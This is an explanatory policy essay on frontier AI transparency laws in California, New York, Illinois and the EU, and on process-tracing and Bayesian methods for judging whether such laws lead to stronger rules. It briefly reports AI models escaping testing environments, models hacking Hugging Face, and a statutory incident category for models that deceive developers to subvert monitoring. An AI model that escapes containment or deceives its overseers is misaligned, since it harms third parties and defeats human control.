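# How to tell whether AI transparency laws are stepping stones, substitutes or ratchets

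## The transparency laws and the three paths they could take

An AI transparency law mainly requires developers of AI models to publish documents and report to government. It does not require them to meet a set safety standard. In September 2025, California enacted the first American transparency law for frontier models, the most capable models of their day. New York's governor signed another that December, and Illinois has since followed. The European Union's AI Act, enacted in 2024, places related duties on developers of general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks without separate training for each.

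People disagree about where AI transparency laws lead. Many of their designers see them as a first step, expecting lawmakers to learn about the risks from developers' filings and then write better rules. Some critics suspect that passing a mild law uses up the political will for a strong one. Others fear that legal duties, once enacted, only grow. Each camp can already cite events that support its view, and they often cite the same ones. Assessing these views has to start with what the laws require.

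### What California requires, and of whom

California's law is Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), formally the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since 1 January 2026. Its full text, which the online archive of AI laws AGORA lists as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), sets two thresholds. A "frontier model" is one whose training took more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic), including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Anyone who has trained or started training such a model is a "frontier developer". A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. Most duties and all civil penalties fall on the large developers.

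It is not entirely clear which companies these are. The San Francisco Public Press, a local news outlet, counted five in September 2025: Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, uses public estimates of training compute as of May 2026 and counts only three models above the threshold, from OpenAI and xAI. The second count is probably too low because outsiders have to estimate training compute.

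A large developer's central duty is to write, publish, implement and comply with a safety framework, which the statute calls a "frontier AI framework". The framework must describe the developer's approach to ten topics, including the capability thresholds at which a model could pose a catastrophic risk, the mitigations that follow, the use of outside assessors, the security of model weights (the numerical parameters that training produces, which are in effect the model) and the risks from models used inside the company. The statute defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying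 out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control.

The statute lists the topics a developer's framework must cover but lets the developer decide what to say about them. This is the main complaint in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation. The group argues that a company could write that it does essentially nothing about these risks because it thinks them unimportant, and that it could drop any commitment by publishing a new version. This seems right based on the statute's text, which doesn't prohibit a weak framework as long as it is honest. But frontier developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so a company that publicly dismissed a danger when its own tests had shown it to be serious would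 be exposed to liability.

In addition to the framework, a transparency report is due before or at the release of each new or substantially modified frontier model. Every frontier developer must give basic facts such as intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, and the extent of third-party involvement. They may redact trade secrets and security-related material if they describe and justify the redactions and keep the original for five years.

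Incident reports go to the state's Office of Emergency Services. A frontier developer has 15 days from discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. Four kinds of event count:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their theft or modification, that results in death or bodily injury;
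- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury;
- a model's use of deception against its own developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

That bar is high enough that if thieves copied a model's weights and nobody was harmed, the developer would have nothing to report under the first heading. Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025), in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*, a commentary for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, pointed out that this lightens the burden on companies but may mean governments learn less that would help them with future harms. The definition of an incident matters more than the deadline for how much evidence the law will generate.

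Large developers must also send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they choose and communicate. The public sees neither these summaries nor the incident reports, since both are exempt from California's public records act. It may eventually see an anonymised, aggregated account of the incidents, which the Office must send to the Legislature and the governor every year from 1 January 2027. The Attorney General must send a similar account of whistleblower reports. The Department of Technology has until the same date to make its first recommendations on whether to update the definitions of who and what the law covers, so none of these accounts or recommendations was due in the law's first year.

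The act's whistleblower protections cover employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Developers may not retaliate against them for reporting a specific and substantial danger, or a breach of the act, to the Attorney General, a federal authority or a responsible superior. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. Employees can sue over a breach of these protections and seek an injunction, and the court may award legal fees to those who win. Only the Attorney General can sue for civil penalties over the act's publication and reporting duties, and a large developer may have to pay up to $1 million per violation. It can be penalized for failing to publish or send a required document, making a false statement, failing to report an incident, or failing to follow its own framework.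 Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but the penalty clause does not cover them.

### New York and the European Union

Late amendments narrowed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, leaving it close to California's law. The European rules have a much lower computing power threshold. The table is based on the statute for California and on CSIS for New York and Europe.

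| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, final text | EU AI Act, general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Over 10^26 operations; fullest duties above $500 million revenue | Same criteria | Basic duties from 10^23 operations; risk duties from 10^25, or if the European AI Office designates the model |
| Core duties | Publish and follow a safety framework; report on each new model | Publish a safety framework; assess and mitigate risks | Documentation and copyright policy; at the upper tier also evaluation, risk mitigation, incident reporting and cybersecurity |
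| Incident reports | 15 days; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | 72 hours; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | 2 to 15 days by severity, under the Code of Practice |
| Outside evaluation | Optional, but disclose it | Optional, but disclose it | Required by the Code of Practice, with exceptions |
| Whistleblowers | Protected | No provision | Protected under a separate EU directive |

The Code of Practice in the last column is a voluntary document that spells out the AI Act's broadly worded duties for the companies that sign it. It requires them to use outside evaluators unless the model is similar to one already considered safe or the company cannot find adequate experts. Signatories need not publish their safety frameworks in full, as Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* noted, so the European regime requires less publication than California's.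 But its substantive requirements go further, and the name "transparency law" fits it least well of the three, because the act itself requires developers to mitigate risk and covers harms, such as violations of fundamental rights, that no American frontier law covers.

### The bill that came first

SB 53 was California's second attempt. Its author, State Senator Scott Wiener, had carried a stricter bill, SB 1047, through the Legislature in 2024. Singer and Phillips-Robins recount that critics attacked that bill because it would have created new liability for harms caused by AI, required developers to build in a way to shut down their models, and made cloud-computing firms check who their customers were. The San Francisco Public Press counted 165 companies and organisations that registered opposition. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024 and asked a group of academics for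 a report to guide the next attempt.

Wiener rebuilt SB 53 around their recommendations in July 2025. According to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*, he ended one message announcing the new version with the words "No liability". A California State Assembly committee analysis describes a July version that required annual third-party audits from 2030, which would have given an auditing industry time to grow. By September, the bill no longer required audits, the maximum fine had fallen from $10 million to $1 million, and the theft of model weights had to be reported only if someone died or was injured. When the San Francisco Public Press asked who had wanted which edit, Wiener's staff said they were unable to answer.

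SB 53 was a retreat from a stronger bill that both chambers of California's legislature had passed. The governor vetoed that bill a year before he signed SB 53. This complicates any claim about what SB 53 displaced, because the most obvious candidate had already failed.

### Four levels of obligation

To say that rules have become stronger, one needs a scale. Four levels are enough for most of the laws and bills in question.

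*Disclosure* means that the developer publishes documents and reports to government. *Verification* means that it submits to an outside audit. California dropped the audit requirement in 2025, and Illinois kept it in its own law, SB 315. A *conduct standard* requires the developer to reach a level of safety that somebody else has set. New York's bill had one when legislators first passed it in June 2025. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), it would have barred the release of models that posed certain risks. *Permission* means that the developer needs a licence before it may proceed. CSIS recalls that OpenAI advocated licensing for powerful frontier models in 2023, though the idea sounds remote now.

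SB 53 does not fit perfectly on the first level, because it also imposes a duty about conduct. A developer that breaks its own framework breaks the law. But the developer wrote the framework and can rewrite it, so no outsider has fixed the level of safety, and it makes most sense to class the law as disclosure. Americans for Responsible Innovation made the same distinction when it listed the lack of verification and the lack of standards as separate defects. Having an auditor confirm that a company kept its promises is of little use if those promises are empty.

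Rules can also expand without changing level. A lower compute threshold, a wider definition of an incident or a shorter deadline would each make a disclosure law more extensive, but it would still be a disclosure law.

### The stepping stone

On the first path, a transparency law's information, institutions or supporters help to bring about stronger rules. Advocates stress the information chain. Developers produce statutory filings, the documents and reports the law requires. Officials and researchers read them and learn, say, that a certain kind of near miss is common. Legislators then pass a follow-on law, one that adds to, changes or replaces the original duties, to address what the filings revealed. If the filings were consistently reassuring, though, they should make lighter rules easier to pass. In the institutional chain, an agency that has learned to read safety assessments becomes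 able to enforce a standard. In the political chain, companies that already publish frameworks come to prefer that their rivals have to do the same.

The ideas behind SB 53 came from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Newsom commissioned after the veto. The report borrowed from an international scientific assessment the idea of an "evidence dilemma", in which lawmakers may entrench useless rules if they act early but may find society unprepared if they wait. It proposed "evidence-generating policy", such as public disclosure, access for outside researchers and the reporting of adverse events, but endorsed no particular bill. The Legislature still took up the report's language, using the phrase "a robust and transparent evidence environment" in SB 53's opening findings. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, which co-sponsored the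 bill, also called it "evidence-generating policy".

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie report published a year after the law passed, with Scott Singer as lead writer, states the view most plainly. It says SB 53 "will not, and should not, be the final chapter" and calls it "a critical first step that will inform the policies that follow". Singer was also a lead writer of the California report. The view is informed, but it comes from people who helped to design the approach, and it is better read as a statement of the law's purpose than as evidence that the law works.

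The designers themselves identified a weakness in this process. The California report warned that "transparency alone is insufficient" and called for independent checks on what companies claim. It cited the tobacco industry as an example of companies distorting public understanding of a risk. The Legislature kept the disclosure but removed the audit. Unchecked evidence can still inform a later law, but it can also mislead the legislators writing it.

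### The substitute

On the second path, the law makes stronger rules less likely than they would have been without it. Lawmakers relieve the pressure to do something about AI by passing a mild statute. They can then tell voters that they have acted, and companies can tell lawmakers that they are already regulated. Legislative fatigue also makes stronger rules less likely, because lawmakers become less willing to return to a subject on which they have recently legislated.

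Critics who say that safety was traded away are the most likely to see the law as a substitute for a stronger one. *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, in the San Francisco Public Press, says of several provisions in the final law that "all were weakened in varying degrees". Alexandra Tsalidis of the Future of Life Institute, which works on extreme risks, told the same outlet that stolen model weights should be "a huge, huge red flag" for the authorities, whether or not anyone has yet been hurt. These are complaints that the law is weak, but a weak law is a substitute only if a stronger one would otherwise have been enacted, which is far from obvious given the veto of SB 1047. The critics' evidence about what legislators cut in August and September 2025 helps, since it identifies provisions that were still in the bill shortly before. It does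 not show that Newsom would have signed a bill with audits and $10 million fines.

Two politicians have described something close to the mechanism. Newsom objected in his veto message that SB 1047, by covering only the largest models, could "give the public a false sense of security". His objection applies at least as well to the bill's weaker successor, SB 53, which also covers only the largest models. Wiener, defending SB 53 to a Republican colleague who worried about innovation, argued that if the state did nothing and something went badly wrong, a strong reaction might squelch the industry. He may have meant that the law would make accidents rarer. A listener could also take him to mean that a light law now would help prevent a heavy one later, which presents the substitute path as a benefit.

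Americans for Responsible Innovation made the most precise version of this argument and applied it to federal law. The group called SB 53 "a good first step for transparency" but "woefully inadequate" as a federal framework. State legislatures pass hundreds of bills a year and can return to a subject, while Congress may take years to amend a statute even when most members agree. A federal copy of SB 53 could therefore lock in a standard that becomes outdated as the technology advances. If it also overrode state law (preemption), the states could not fix the problem with their own laws.

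### The ratchet

On the third path, obligations grow whatever the evidence shows, and nobody withdraws them. People cite alarming reports as grounds for more rules, and reassuring ones as evidence that the rules work or that the reporting is too narrow to catch the problem. Agencies, auditors and compliance departments come to depend on the obligations, while the cost of keeping an obsolete one is spread so thinly that no one campaigns to repeal it.

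The complaints that feed this fear come mostly from industry and free-market think tanks. R Street Institute's *California regulation frenzy risks burgeoning AI industry* placed SB 53 within a "sweeping package of AI laws" and warned that its reports could expose trade secrets and "impose heavy compliance burdens". Transformer reported that opponents told Wiener's office much the same in 2025, adding that companies would face needless paperwork and a patchwork of state laws. These complaints don't establish a ratchet, in which duties accumulate regardless of what the filings contain, because a law can be burdensome from the start without becoming more so.

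The statute partly supports the worry. The disclosure duties have no expiry date, and the legislature found that smaller companies' models may one day pose catastrophic risks and that "additional legislation may be needed". Its findings don't mention the possibility that less might be needed. But the statute also includes modest ways to loosen the requirements. The Department of Technology's yearly review could as easily recommend raising the compute threshold as lowering it, and the Office of Emergency Services can let developers satisfy California's incident-reporting duty by meeting an equivalent federal one. The California report concludes from history that early choices create "enduring path dependencies", and therefore that the first law should be designed carefully. A believer in the ratchet could accept the same premise and conclude that legislators should hesitate to pass a first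 law at all.

### The no-effect account

All three paths assume that the transparency law affects later rules, but it may not. On the no-effect account, whether later rules pass depends on other things, such as an accident, a jump in what models can do, an election or a lobbying campaign. These pressures would have produced roughly the same rules even if SB 53 had never passed.

*OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reported that in the summer of 2026 OpenAI was asking the state to toughen a law it had opposed. The company's own models had escaped testing and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers. The hack seems to have changed OpenAI's position, and that didn't require a filing under the law. Under the law's wording, the hack may not even have qualified as a critical safety incident. It caused no injuries and less than $1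 billion in damage, so only the clause on models that deceive their developers could have covered it.

Even this case is ambiguous, because OpenAI asked California to strengthen an existing act, SB 53, which already had definitions that could be widened and an agency that could be given more power. Without the act, the same shock might have produced a slower or different response. Supporters of the stepping-stone view can fairly say that SB 53 was useful because it gave California a law to amend.

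### Why the paths are easy to confuse

On 18 November 2026 Newsom published recommendations for strengthening the state's AI safety laws. Under them, the state would set baseline standards for AI companies, require independent testing throughout training and deployment, expand incident reporting, and be able to order an emergency shutdown of a dangerous model. According to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026), the recommendations would also allow caps on recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. Newsom had already signed two bills on independent verifiers and auditors, SB 813 and AB 1405. If the Legislature adopted the recommendations, California would move from disclosure through verification to a conduct standard, and the caps would come close to a permission requirement.

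This is growth, which both the stepping stone and the ratchet predict. On the stepping-stone view, a year of operating SB 53 taught the state where the law fell short. On the ratchet view, evidence didn't move the governor, since he proposed to climb two or three levels before the first annual incident report was due. But the statute allows the Office of Emergency Services to pass incident reports to the governor in confidence, so he may have seen evidence that outsiders haven't. The growth also fits the no-effect account, because other concerns may have prompted the proposal. Random Lengths News cites dozens of incidents in which models escaped their testing environments as background, and Varona (2026) reported in *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework* that the state wanted to close a gap in federal oversight.

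A lack of further legislation is no easier to interpret. Suppose a state passes a transparency law and then nothing further for five years. The law may have been a substitute for stronger rules, or it may have been sufficient, with developers publishing serious frameworks, few incidents occurring, and legislators having good reason to turn to other matters. The two cases differ only in whether stronger rules would have come, and been warranted, without the law, and the legislative record doesn't include bills that were never written. Supporters' statements don't always show whether they want stronger rules later. American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandated transparency "the right starting point", arguing that the technology changes too fast for prescriptive rules to keep up. Someone who holds that view could want stricter rules next year or none for a decade.

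Whether a transparency law seems to be leading to stronger rules may also depend on when one looks. In an analysis that ran to June 2026, CSIS judged that SB 1047's shutdown requirement had lost traction, noting that none of the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York contained one. Five months later, California's governor recommended that the state have the power to order a shutdown. CSIS's judgement was reasonable given the bills then available, but anyone who had concluded from it that SB 53 was a substitute would have had to withdraw that conclusion before the end of the year.

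## What a sign must show to tell the paths apart

Social scientists use process tracing to explain a single event, such as why a legislature passed a reform in one year and not another, when they lack many similar events to compare it with. The researcher lists the rival explanations, works out what traces each would have left, and looks for those traces in documents, interviews and the order of events. Collier (2011), in *Understanding Process Tracing*, teaches the method with a Sherlock Holmes story, in which the suspects stand for hypotheses and the clues for observations. The method suits transparency laws because three American states and the European Union are too small a sample for statistics.

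A sign helps only if it is more likely under one account than under another. Newsom's November 2026 recommendations help little, because they fit the stepping-stone, ratchet and no-effect accounts.

### Four tests

Van Evera's *Guide to critical thinking, research, data and theory* sorts predictions by how certain and how unique they are. A prediction is certain if the account is very unlikely to be true when the prediction fails, and unique if it follows from no known rival account. Combining the two properties gives four tests. The examples in the last column concern the claim that SB 53's filings led California to pass a stronger law.

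| Test | Prediction | If researchers find the trace | If they don't | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | Neither certain nor unique | Slight support | Slight doubt | The new law's sponsor once called SB 53 a first step |
| Hoop | Certain but not unique | The account survives but gains little | The account fails | Somebody in government received the filings before the new law was final |
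| Smoking gun | Unique but not certain | Strong support | Little doubt | A drafting memo traces a clause to a particular filing |
| Doubly decisive | Certain and unique | The account wins and its rivals fail | The account fails | A complete drafting record gives the origin of every clause |

The names come from criminal cases. A suspect who was out of town on the day of the murder is innocent, but being in town proves little. Someone holding a smoking gun moments after the shot is probably guilty, though most murderers are never seen with one. Van Evera adds that tests that settle the matter both ways are rare, and that most predictions in political science are straws in the wind.

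Even a simple hoop test can rule out one version of the stepping-stone claim. California's first annual incident report was not due until after Newsom had published his recommendations, so it can't have prompted them. The test doesn't rule out the possibility that confidential reports he saw earlier prompted them.

Smoking guns are hard to judge because most of them are things that people said. Suppose a governor vetoes a strict bill and writes that SB 53 already deals with the problem. Even a governor who would have vetoed the bill anyway has good reason to say this, since it makes the veto look less like indifference. Fairfield and Charman (2017), in *Explicit Bayesian analysis for process tracing*, advise researchers to define such evidence as "source S stated X", and then to ask how likely the source would be to say it under each account. On that approach, the veto message favours the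 substitute, but by much less than its wording suggests.

The labels also depend on what the investigator already believes. In Collier's Holmes story, the dead man was carrying a surgical knife. If such knives are extremely rare, the knife is a smoking gun, and if they are only slightly unusual, it is a straw in the wind. Collier therefore treats the four categories as a heuristic. Fairfield and Charman would drop them, because evidence always supports a hypothesis by degrees rather than passing or failing it. They cite another scholar's example of a smoking gun, a trace with a 20% chance of appearing if the hypothesis was true and a 5% chance if it was false, and consider it too weak to deserve the name. The labels seem useful for planning what to look for, but combining the findings requires something closer to numerical weighing.

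### Weighing a sign against each rival

The arithmetic is Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence. For two rival accounts it is:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are how much more probable one account seemed than the other before the evidence, and the posterior odds are how much more probable it seems after. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if one account is true, divided by its probability if the rival is true. If the ratio is one, the evidence doesn't help us choose between them, however dramatic it is.

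Fairfield's research on Chile shows why researchers need to work out this ratio separately for each rival explanation. In 2005, Chile's right-wing opposition accepted the repeal of a tax subsidy that mostly benefited the rich. Fairfield argues that it did so because the opposition's presidential candidate had blamed the government for inequality during the campaign, and the president responded by publicly challenging the opposition to support the repeal. One rival explanation is that Chile's party system encourages consensus. Another is that the opposition's wealthy supporters had less to lose by 2005, because fewer assets still qualified for the subsidy.

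Officials told Fairfield that the government had considered the same repeal several times before and dropped it each time because the right resisted. Fairfield and Charman judge this testimony about 1,000 times more likely if her explanation is true than if the party-system explanation is, since the party system had not changed in the meantime. They judge it only about twice as likely under her explanation as under the one about shrinking assets, so it does little to tell those two apart.

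It is a mistake to ask whether a sign favours "stepping stone" over "not stepping stone", because the second category includes the substitute, ratchet and no-effect accounts. A sign may be common under one of these and rare under another.

The accounts on the list must exclude each other and, as far as possible, cover every explanation. Two accounts can include the same causes and still exclude each other if they disagree about how those causes work together, as Bennett (2022) points out in *A Seminal Achievement*, a review of a later book by Fairfield and Charman. No one can be sure that the list is complete, because the best explanation may be one that nobody has thought of.

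The stepping-stone, substitute and ratchet accounts are hard to treat as mutually exclusive, because one transparency law could make audits more likely and licensing less likely. In a 2019 addendum to his article, Collier notes that rival explanations may coincide or even include one another. The most practical solution is to ask about one duty in one jurisdiction over one period, and to treat each account as a claim about the law's main effect on that duty. SB 53 could then be a stepping stone to audits and a substitute for licensing without contradiction.

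### An example with four accounts

The numbers in this example are made up for illustration. Suppose an observer with no initial view gives each of the four accounts a probability of 0.25. Within two years, the state adds a requirement for outside audits. The observer then checks whether the new law relies on a filing required by law, for instance by addressing a problem that a developer's report revealed.

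| | Stepping stone | Substitute | Ratchet | No effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting probability of the account | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Chance of an audit duty within two years, if the account is true | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Probability of the account after the audit duty | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Chance that the new law relies on a filing, if the account is true | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
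| Probability of the account if the law does rely on one | 0.64 | 0.04 | 0.26 | 0.06 |
| Probability of the account if a search finds no reliance | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.31 | 0.37 |

To update, the observer multiplies each account's current probability by the chance of the sign under that account, then divides by the total so the results add up to one. The chances of an audit duty under the four accounts already add up to one, so they are also the probabilities after the audit duty. For the filing, the products are 0.15, 0.01, 0.06 and 0.015, which add up to 0.235, and 0.15 divided by 0.235 is about 0.64.

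The audit duty makes the substitute account less probable but leaves the other three equally probable. A supporter of the stepping-stone view could truthfully say that the new duty raised its probability from 0.25 to 0.30, but it did the same for the ratchet and no-effect accounts. Growth alone doesn't separate these three accounts, but the reason for it partly does. If the new law relies on a filing, the stepping stone becomes ten times as probable as no effect, when before the two were equal.

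Failing to find any reliance on a filing is less informative. It lowers the probability of the stepping-stone path only from 0.30 to 0.20, because even on that path half of new audit laws would not rely on a filing. It is evidence only if somebody has looked in the right places. California keeps incident reports confidential, so a bill could rely on one without any public record of it. The strength of the evidence also depends on how long the absence has lasted.

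Fairfield and Charman suggest repeating the calculation with different starting guesses to see how much the results depend on them. If both signs appeared, a sceptic who began with 0.70 on no effect and 0.10 on each of the others would end at about 0.32 on no effect and 0.46 on the stepping stone. So people who start far apart would move closer together, if they accept the chances in the table.

The 0.20 for the ratchet is probably the least reliable number. Campaigners who want more rules regardless of the evidence will still cite an alarming filing, perhaps as often as legislators who learned from it. If the 0.20 becomes 0.50, the stepping stone and the ratchet tie at 0.46, and the filing no longer helps to choose between them. Fairfield and Charman warn that numbers like these can hide ambiguity behind "false precision", and think they are more useful for finding out where people disagree.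 Here, people disagree about whether legislators learned from the filing or merely cited it.

A filing can't have inspired a clause that appeared in drafts written before the filing existed. For example, California's legislators cut an audit requirement from SB 53 before anyone had filed under the law. If the state revives that requirement and cites a filing in support, the citation is weaker evidence that the state learned from the filing than it would be for a duty nobody had proposed before.

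### What could mislead an observer

An accident or attack can lead to new law by itself, as the July 2026 hack of Hugging Face may yet do. Almost every account predicts that stronger rules are likely after such a shock, so their passage does less to show which account is right. The best test is to compare places that experienced the same shock with and without a transparency law. If states without one adopt the same duties at the same speed, that supports the no-effect account. If states that already had a law act sooner, by amending definitions that others must write from scratch, the law mattered even though the shock prompted them to act.

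Some states may also pass both weak and strong laws simply because their legislators favor regulating AI. Van Evera calls a relationship spurious when a third factor causes both of the things that seem connected. California is an obvious candidate. Its legislature passed the stricter SB 1047 a year before SB 53, so SB 53 can't have created the support for strict rules. A third factor can also make a mild law look like a substitute. A governor who dislikes regulation may sign a mild law and later veto a strict one for the same reason, without the mild law having influenced the veto. Van Evera's "method of difference" would compare similar states that differ in whether they passed a transparency law. Ideally, both states would be equally keen to regulate AI, but one would have run out of time in its legislative session. Only three states have passed such laws, so there may be no pair that good.

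It is also easy to count the same evidence twice. When a Chilean finance official and the former president told Fairfield similar stories about the tax repeal, she and Charman treated the two interviews as one piece of evidence, because colleagues in government would have shared their analysis. If, in the example above, a bill's official findings rely on a filing and the sponsor's press release then repeats the point, counting both at full weight would raise the stepping stone's probability from 0.64 to 0.85, although the observer has learned almost nothing from the press release. Its weight depends on how probable it was under each account once the findings had been written, and it was very likely under all of them. Laws can be dependent in the same way. New York's final text is close to California's, so what happens in the two states should not count as two separate experiments.

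Scholars disagree more about what to do when researchers choose their signs after they know the result. Some political scientists want researchers to register their hypotheses in advance, or to record which evidence they had seen when they formed them. Fairfield and Charman (2018), in *The Bayesian foundations of iterative research in qualitative social science*, argue that this is unnecessary because the probability of a piece of evidence under a given account doesn't depend on when the researcher found it, so old evidence counts as much as new. They think that comparing explicit rival accounts already protects against seeing only what one hopes to see.

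Fairfield and Charman (2022), in *Iterative Research*, add that "Occam factors" help to control explanations invented after the fact by penalizing those flexible enough to have fitted many different outcomes. The shrinking-assets explanation for Chile could have accounted for a repeal in any of several years, so its fit with 2005 counts less in its favor.

Their logic seems right, but it depends on honest estimates of the probabilities. They concede in their 2017 article that social scientists have no clear procedure for turning this kind of evidence into numbers. Many of the people who judge AI laws also helped design them or lobbied against them. Writing down the signs and rough probabilities beforehand takes little effort and makes it harder to change a 0.20 to a 0.50 once the answer is known. Observers can still add signs later if they disclose that they did.

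### Whether rules also loosen

The stepping stone and the ratchet are the hardest accounts to separate, because both lead to stronger rules when the evidence is alarming. To tell them apart, a sign must show whether rules also loosen when the evidence is reassuring. If lawmakers are learning from filings, a run of good results should sometimes lead them to raise a compute threshold, lengthen a deadline or drop a report that nobody needs. In a ratchet, the rules would stay as they are or keep growing.

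Supporters and critics both need this two-directional test because, as Van Evera warns, a theory that fits every possible outcome can't be tested. A supporter of SB 53 holds such a theory if they treat new rules as proof of learning and the absence of new rules as proof that the law is sufficient. So does a critic who dismisses every repeal as a temporary pause in the ratchet.

Loosening the rules is stronger evidence for a stepping stone than leaving them alone is for a ratchet. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that after three years of reassuring filings the chance of some loosening is 0.30 on the stepping-stone path and 0.03 in a ratchet. If the rules do loosen, that favours the stepping stone by ten to one. If they don't, the probabilities are 0.70 and 0.97, which favour the ratchet by only about 1.4 to one. The second ratio is small because legislatures are busy and it is easiest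 for them to leave a harmless rule in place. It would take five independent jurisdictions, all with reassuring evidence and none loosening its rules, to favour the ratchet by about five to one. States that copy each other's laws are not independent, so five of them would favour it by less.

As with growth, the reason for loosening matters. A new governor, a lobbying campaign or federal preemption could lead to cuts in the rules even if nobody had read a filing. Such cuts would be evidence against a ratchet because they remove obligations, but they would not show that lawmakers respond to evidence, and they would fit the no-effect account just as well.

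It is harder to decide what evidence counts as reassuring. A year with no reported incidents in California could mean that models were safe, or it could reflect SB 53's narrow definition of an incident. Developers' own risk assessments are no more reliable, because nobody has to check them. Lawmakers who kept the rules unchanged after such a year might doubt the evidence rather than be ignoring it. The test would be much more informative if outside auditors had confirmed the good results, so California may need to require verification before anyone can tell whether it is willing to remove duties.

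## Follow-on bills and the information they cite

If legislators learn from the documents that transparency laws require, their later bills should show some trace of it. A sponsor who found a problem in a developer's safety framework would have good reason to mention it, and committee staff would probably footnote it. The most direct way to look for a stepping stone is to read each later bill, along with its official findings and committee analyses, and note where the information came from.

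Illinois's SB 315, a 2026 law, requires audits, and two California laws from the same year, SB 813 and AB 1405, prepare for them. There is no sign so far that a statutory filing prompted any of the three. But the ideas in these laws are older than the filings, so this is weaker evidence than it seems that filings don't lead to new laws.

### A coding rule

For each bill, a coder first records the highest level of obligation it adds for frontier developers: disclosure, verification, a conduct standard or permission. The coder records "none" for a bill that puts no duty on developers, even if it creates an office or a profession that a later bill could use.

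The coder then records when a legislator introduced the bill and when the relevant duty first appeared in its text. These dates can be more than a year apart, because legislators sometimes replace the text of an old bill and keep its number. SB 53's duties began on 1 January 2026, so no filing under an American transparency law can have inspired anything drafted before then.

The last entry is the kind of information the bill relies on: a statutory filing, a voluntary disclosure, a press report or none. A bill can rely on more than one. It relies on a source only if its text, its findings or a committee analysis uses what the source reported as a reason for the new duty. Listing SB 53 as existing law or copying its definitions doesn't count. A news story that reports the contents of a filing counts as a filing, because the reporter would have had nothing to report without the law. An essay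 by a company's chief executive counts as a voluntary disclosure, even if the company also files under SB 53.

Several developers published safety frameworks before any law required them to, and a committee might cite one without saying which version it read. The code should depend on the date of that version. Two people should code each bill separately and compare results, because it takes judgement to tell whether a committee used a document or merely mentioned it.

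### Illinois's audit requirement

SB 315 shows why the rule needs two dates. LegiScan's *IL SB0315*, a record of the bill's progress, dates the bill's introduction to 24 January 2025, almost a year before anyone could have filed under SB 53. Judged by that date alone, filings could not have inspired the bill. But it was titled "BUSINESS-TECH" and was probably a placeholder, and nothing happened to it between April 2025 and May 2026.

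Senator Mary Edly-Allen filed the first of four amendments on 11 May 2026. The amendment of 19 May, published as the Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), replaced everything after the enacting clause with an AI safety act. The Senate passed the bill 52 to 5 and the House passed it 110 to 0, and both had finished with it by 29 May. Legislators could therefore have read almost five months of filings before they adopted the duties.

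The May amendment requires a large developer to hire an independent third party every year, starting on 1 January 2028, to audit its compliance with the act's rules on frameworks and disclosure. The auditor gets access to unredacted documents. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the result. The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied, describes any material deviations and assesses its internal controls. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. This is verification on the four-level scale, because the auditor checks whether the developer kept its promises and met the act's requirements, without judging whether the promises were good enough.

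The text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* contains no explanation of where the audit idea came from. The version the Senate sent to the House has no findings between the short title and the definitions, so the code for information is "none".

The bill does rely heavily on SB 53 as a model. *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, describes the three American laws as sharing one "core regulatory template", with Illinois closely following the others' definitions and thresholds. The borrowing probably made the law easier to pass, because developers that already had to meet nearly identical duties in California had less to lose from a third similar law. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported SB 315. This is some evidence for the political chain, in which companies already under a rule become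 willing to see it spread, but it isn't evidence that anybody learned from the filings.

Someone drafting an audit clause in May 2026 could also have copied one of several earlier models without reading any filings. According to CSIS, the first version of New York's RAISE Act required outside evaluation, but legislators removed the requirement after fierce opposition, much as California's legislators did with SB 53. Michigan's H.B. 4668, which was not close to passing by June 2026, would also require outside evaluation, while Massachusetts's S. 2630 would leave it optional.

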